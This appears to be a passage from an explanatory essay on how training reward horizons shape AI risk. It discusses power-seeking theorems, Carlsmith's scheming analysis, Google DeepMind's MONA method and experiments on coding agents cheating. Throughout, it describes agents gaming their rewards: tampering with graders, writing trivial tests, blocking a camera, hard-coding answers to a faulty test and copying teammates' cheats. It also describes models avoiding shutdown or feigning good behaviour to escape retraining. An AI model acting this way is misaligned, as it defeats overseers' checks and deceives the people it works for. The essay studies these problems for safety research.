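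He is right about what the theorems prove. Turner and colleagues agree that developers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The 0.3 penalty for each letter shows that a simple design choice can reverse the count, but not that developers could find an equally simple penalty for gaining control of computers or money.

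Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a reply that allows for developers being careful. Training constrains an agent's goal only in the situations that training covers. For example, during training in the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent could learn to seek either the coin or the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

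Krakovna and Kramar consider all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. Rearranging the rewards of states that never appeared in training leaves the agent's training behaviour optimal, so the counting argument applies to those states. They prove that at least $n/(n+1)$ of these goals favour avoiding shutdown, where $n$ is the number of states that the agent could reach and revisit often enough. With nine such states, that is at least 90% of the goals.

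The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones, and that rewards are never negative. It also assumes that the agent discounts later rewards only slightly and can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifications for later work to examine.

The random choice of goal is the hardest of these to accept, because it brings back the assumption that Thorstad disputes. A model's pretraining text and network design make some goals much easier to learn than others. The proof also depends on states the agent can revisit. No unfinished text recurs, so $n$ is zero in the token-as-action framing. The result could apply to a long episode if the reward depends on conditions that can last or recur, such as a server still running.

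In a later post, *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner argues that any prediction of this kind needs assumptions about how an AI chooses its plans. He is responding to the claim that the danger comes from the plans themselves, since a random plan that achieved some extraordinary technical feat would probably be deadly. Turner replies that calling a plan "random" already assumes something about how the AI chooses. An AI averse to lying would choose different plans from one that hates people.

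A commenter on the post answers that counting plans could still be a good first explanation. Someone who tries to trap more than 55% of the particles in two connected containers of gas on one side will fail in practice, because so few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. They could do it in principle by closing the door between the containers at exactly the right moments.

Counting the possible responses is a bad first explanation of what a language model writes. Almost all possible responses are gibberish that runs to the length limit. Models still routinely write short, sensible answers, because training has made those far more probable. Counting possible outcomes might work better for long runs, if developers reward results so strongly that the habits a model learned from human text no longer affect what it does.

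## How far ahead training rewards a model to look

Developers decide how much of a run each reward covers, and this choice affects which dangers arise more than the unit of action does. A model that acts one token at a time can still learn to prepare something many turns in advance, but only if the reward covers those later turns.

### A two-turn choice

Suppose a model can either answer a question from memory or first fetch information with a tool. Answering immediately gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the run. Fetching gives no reward in the first turn but leads to a better answer in the second, which gives a reward of 0.9.

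If developers score each response alone, answering is worth 0.6 and fetching is worth 0. If they score the whole episode, fetching is worth $0.9\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor per turn, so it is worth more than answering whenever $\gamma$ is greater than 2/3. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token instead, answering would be worth more again if fetching delayed the reward by more than 40 tokens.

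The penalty for diverging from the reference model makes these choices less extreme, but they still differ greatly. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that picks each option half the time, the best policy fetches 95% of the time when training rewards the whole episode ($\gamma = 1$) and 0.2% when it rewards each response separately.

The model might also have a third option in the first turn, which is to tamper with the program that grades the second answer. This earns nothing at once and 1 in the next turn, so it is worth $\gamma$. Fetching is worth only $0.9\gamma$, so any discount factor high enough to make fetching better than answering at once makes tampering better still. The model does best to answer at once when $\gamma$ is below 0.6 and to tamper when it is above 0.6.

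### Dangers at each horizon

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers wouldn't want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step hacks from multi-step hacks, in which at least two steps are necessary for the high return and none is enough alone. Flattery is one of its single-step examples, since a user may give a high rating to a response that agrees with them. The table also lists dangers that reach beyond the episode.

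| Danger | Example | Horizon that rewards it | Framing that can express it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a grader within one response | Flattering the user, or padding an answer for a grader that prefers long ones | One response | All three |
| Preparing a later exploit over several turns | Changing the grader now to score higher in the next turn | Several turns | Episode-level, with tokens or responses as actions |
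| Acting on later episodes or on training itself | Giving up reward in this episode so that the next one pays more | Several episodes, or the whole training run | None of the three, unless the "episode" includes the later runs |

A longer horizon adds to the dangerous behaviors that training can reward, without removing those it already rewards over a short horizon. For example, a model that can change its grader over two turns can still flatter the user in each turn.

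The response-as-action framing assumes that a response doesn't influence what comes next, so it cannot represent an exploit that takes several turns. An evaluator who uses it might check each response separately and find nothing wrong. Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be much harder to detect, partly because an early step can make the evaluation of later steps unreliable. Power-seeking of the kind the theorems describe also requires a horizon of several turns or more, since an agent has to gain an option before it can use it.

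We have to treat a series of episodes as one long run to describe a model that influences later episodes. If the model could also influence its own training, the state would have to include its parameters, which the three framings normally hold fixed.

### Where an episode ends

Training can pressure a model to care about consequences beyond the end of what developers call an episode. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of the word. The intuitive episode is whatever natural unit the developers pick, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period over which training directly pressures the model to care about the consequences of its actions.

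If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens later can affect the updates to the model. It can be much shorter, though. To find its length, we have to trace which consequences of an action affect the updates, because we can't infer it from what developers call an episode.

Carlsmith gives an example in which developers train 1,000 agents to play the video game StarCraft, then let each play 100 games and keep the agent that does best in the last one. If an agent could sacrifice early games to do better in the last, this second layer of selection would favour doing so, even though each game looks like an episode. Similarly, in next-token prediction, the loss on later tokens also shapes the computation at earlier ones, so treating each prediction as an episode would underestimate how far ahead training reaches.

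Developers can also extend an episode by accident. Carlsmith's full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), examines whether models might behave well in training in order to gain power later. It warns against editing the rewards of finished episodes. If developers did this, a model that cared about its recorded reward would have a reason to protect the record for as long as anyone could change it.

The definition is less clear-cut when a supervisor rewards an action for its expected effects. Suppose a company rewards a model immediately for decisions that seem likely to raise profits over many years. No update depends on the actual profits, so Carlsmith counts the incentivized episode as short. Yet the policy that earns the most reward might really aim at long-term profit.

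A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calls the concept confused and thinks this invalidates some of his conclusions about how likely models are to have goals that extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith concedes that a model with a longer-term goal could earn more reward within the episode, for instance because the goal is simpler and leaves more of the model's capacity for the task. So the concept helps identify which consequences can affect training updates, but it doesn't limit which goals training can favour.

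### Early experiments on incentives that cross episodes

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues designed a prisoner's dilemma to test whether an algorithm crosses such a boundary. Each step's reward starts at −1. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current step's reward, while cooperating adds 1 to the next step's, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, intending to make each step a separate episode and lead agents to defect.

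Agents that learned by a plain policy gradient almost never cooperated. When the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, agents often cooperated, especially in large populations. Each learner's own updates still did not account for future rewards, but learners that had been cooperating tended to have higher rewards and so were more likely to be copied.

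Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, failed without any outer layer of selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. An agent usually repeats its last action, and rewards are higher after cooperating than after defecting. It therefore mostly cooperates when rewards are high and defects when they are low. This can make the two actions look about equally good, even though defecting always gives a higher immediate reward.

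Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. This brought cooperation close to the level of plain policy gradient in most of the tests, but it didn't work in their simulated recommendation system.

These agents had a policy with a single adjustable number, so the experiments are weak evidence of how strong such incentives are in language models. Language model developers do compare training runs and keep the better ones, which is a weak form of the same outer selection. Carlsmith expects selection by researchers to matter much less than the gradient updates.

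### Optimising one step at a time

Developers could keep the horizon short to avoid multi-step hacks, but in the two-turn case they would then lose the benefit of fetching. Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to keep some of that benefit. They call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. The training works as follows:

1. The model acts in the environment for a whole episode.
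2. The training program splits the episode into steps, such as single responses.
3. An overseer rates how useful each step is likely to be later, without seeing what it led to.
4. The program adds this rating to any reward that the step earned immediately.
5. It updates the model on each step's own total and ignores everything that later steps earned.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected future reward. MONA replaces the second term with approval:

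$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[ r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \right]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval.

In the two-turn case, suppose the overseer gives fetching an approval of 0.8 because better information usually helps, and gives changing the grader 0 because they see no reason for the model to do it. Answering at once still earns 0.6. Fetching is now the best first step, and the extra reward that the altered grader would give in the second turn isn't counted. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the exploit, as long as changing the grader doesn't look useful to them.

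Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model under this objective has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for example by making a poor plan look promising to a human rater.

MONA also provably finds the best policy for the environment's reward if the approval equals the future reward available under that policy. A short horizon therefore need not reduce the reward a policy earns, but such approval would be dangerous when the reward is flawed. In the two-turn case, it would give 0.9 to fetching and 1 to changing the grader. The method's safety depends on an overseer who approves of steps for reasons that people understand, even when other steps would earn more reward from the environment.

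### Three test environments

The first environment is a two-step programming task. Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten test cases for a problem, then a program to pass them. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they cover the problem. The program's score is mainly the share of Gemini's own tests that it passes.

After about 500 updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was repeating one trivial test ten times and writing programs that passed it without solving the problem. For a sorting task, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model earned a lower score in training but did better on high-quality held-out tests. Both versions received the same scores for the same work and differed only in whether the program's score also counted towards the choice of tests.

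The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already so good at such problems that training would otherwise have improved it little. The prompt makes the experiment less realistic, and they suspect it affected what the model explored.

In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above that limit. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, so its decisions depended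 on nationality. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates from data that the original researchers released.

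| Training | Did the task as intended | Blocked the camera and scored twice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Farquhar and colleagues also used this grid to vary the horizon. Agents that optimised over more steps hacked the reward more often. When approval was noisy, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA made it stop. So MONA changes what training rewards, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

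Still, an agent that looks less far ahead doesn't always do worse. The researchers construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets the best possible return, 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. The first agent is lucky, because the path that looks best immediately also turns out best in the end. An agent trained with MONA could stumble into the start of a long exploit in the same way, so MONA removes the incentive to pursue such exploits but doesn't guarantee that they won't happen.

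### The price of a short horizon

A model trained with MONA misses strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go with the help of a move that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have rated that move badly. In the two-turn case, an overseer who thinks that fetching is worth only 0.5 trains the model to answer at once and loses 0.3 per question. Because of such losses, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They developed it for future models whose hacks people may be unable to detect.

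Training rewards the hacks again if the overseer improves its approval in the obvious way, by checking how each step turned out. If the overseer in the two-turn case waits for the second score, changing the grader earns 1 again. Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen in a loan task, where they based the approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The trained model learned to write summaries that let nationality influence that decision.

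MONA can't prevent flattery, or any other exploit that fits in one step, so developers need steps short enough for an overseer to judge. A reasoning model can write more than 20,000 tokens in one response, so a lot can go wrong in a step that spans a whole response.

A later post, *MONA three month later*, compares MONA with ordinary training on human feedback. When people rate single responses and the model learns from each rating separately, the training is already myopic and reliant on human approval. A chatbot trained this way has a reason to flatter users but not to prepare an exploit for a later turn. MONA can also use rewards from an environment, over one step or a few.

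All these results depend on the overseer, and a real overseer would be less reliable than the ideal one in the grid. Heath replaced the ideal approval with classifiers trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best version never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely manages to do anything has few chances to hack. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setup once. Longer training could lead to competence, hacking, or both.

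### Cheating by coding agents

Recent evidence on agents shows that an exploit can also spread without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to write special cases for the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

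Agents built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then varied what the agents saw before submitting. Some saw a shared record containing a teammate's cheat, and some read a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 4 of 68 |
| An empty record and the sentence about acceptance | 30 of 68 |
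| A teammate's cheat, without a label or the sentence | 54 of 84 |
| A teammate's cheat with the label "accepted", and the sentence | 81 of 84 |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but large differences help separate two explanations. Agents in the second row had no cheat to copy, so the news about how the system accepts work must have been enough to change their behaviour. Agents in the third row had no sign of approval, so an example was also enough. Vaid therefore suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission to cheat and a method.

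The result also varied by model. With one accepted cheat in the record, 86% of the gpt-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, and 58% of the gpt-5.6-terra agents did, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Real incidents are harder to interpret. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, cheating spread among those agents through a shared library of accepted work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it isn't yet clear how strongly cheating spreads this way. In one incident, the agents that found the others' exploits were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter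 decided which agents saw a cheat.

These cheats need only a short horizon, because an agent could write one in a single submission without preparation. Farquhar and colleagues list hard-coded test answers among the hacks that MONA can't prevent. An episode-level description is still useful, because the record from earlier rounds changed what agents did in later ones. But this effect of the environment doesn't show that any agent planned across rounds.

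The experiments also don't show that the agents had acquired a lasting goal of passing tests. The models' parameters stayed fixed, and the agents received no reward after cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the carry-over therefore seems to have depended on the text of the conversation. Something in earlier training presumably made these models ready to cheat when they saw an example, but Vaid didn't study how they were trained.

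### The reward's horizon and the model's horizon

A model can have goals that extend beyond the period over which it was rewarded in training. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could learn exactly that goal, or the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. If both goals earn the same reward within the ten minutes, training updates won't correct the longer-term one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for MONA, since a model whose developers have given it a character may pursue exploits that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

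The same reward can also teach different things. A blog post, *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), quotes a study in which learning to hack rewards made a model misbehave in other ways. Researchers reduced this effect by adding one line to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable. They suspect that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate reward hacking with bad character, and that the line broke the association. If they are right, we can't predict what a model will learn from an exploit just by knowing how much reward the exploit earned.

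Carlsmith thinks the length of training episodes affects the chance that a model acquires goals that extend beyond them. *Scheming AIs* describes how such a goal might show in behaviour. Suppose developers train a model to help with science, and it learns to follow its curiosity even when that is harmful. They then test it by giving it a chance to do so. If the model cares only about the current episode, it has no reason to hold back, because any retraining will come after the episode ends. If it wants to satisfy its curiosity over all time, it may behave well to avoid the retraining, though Carlsmith isn't certain that it would.

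A harmless model would also pass this test, so failing it is more informative than passing it. The test also gets weaker as episodes get longer. In a run that lasts for days, even a model that cares only about the current episode may behave well so that nobody stops it halfway.
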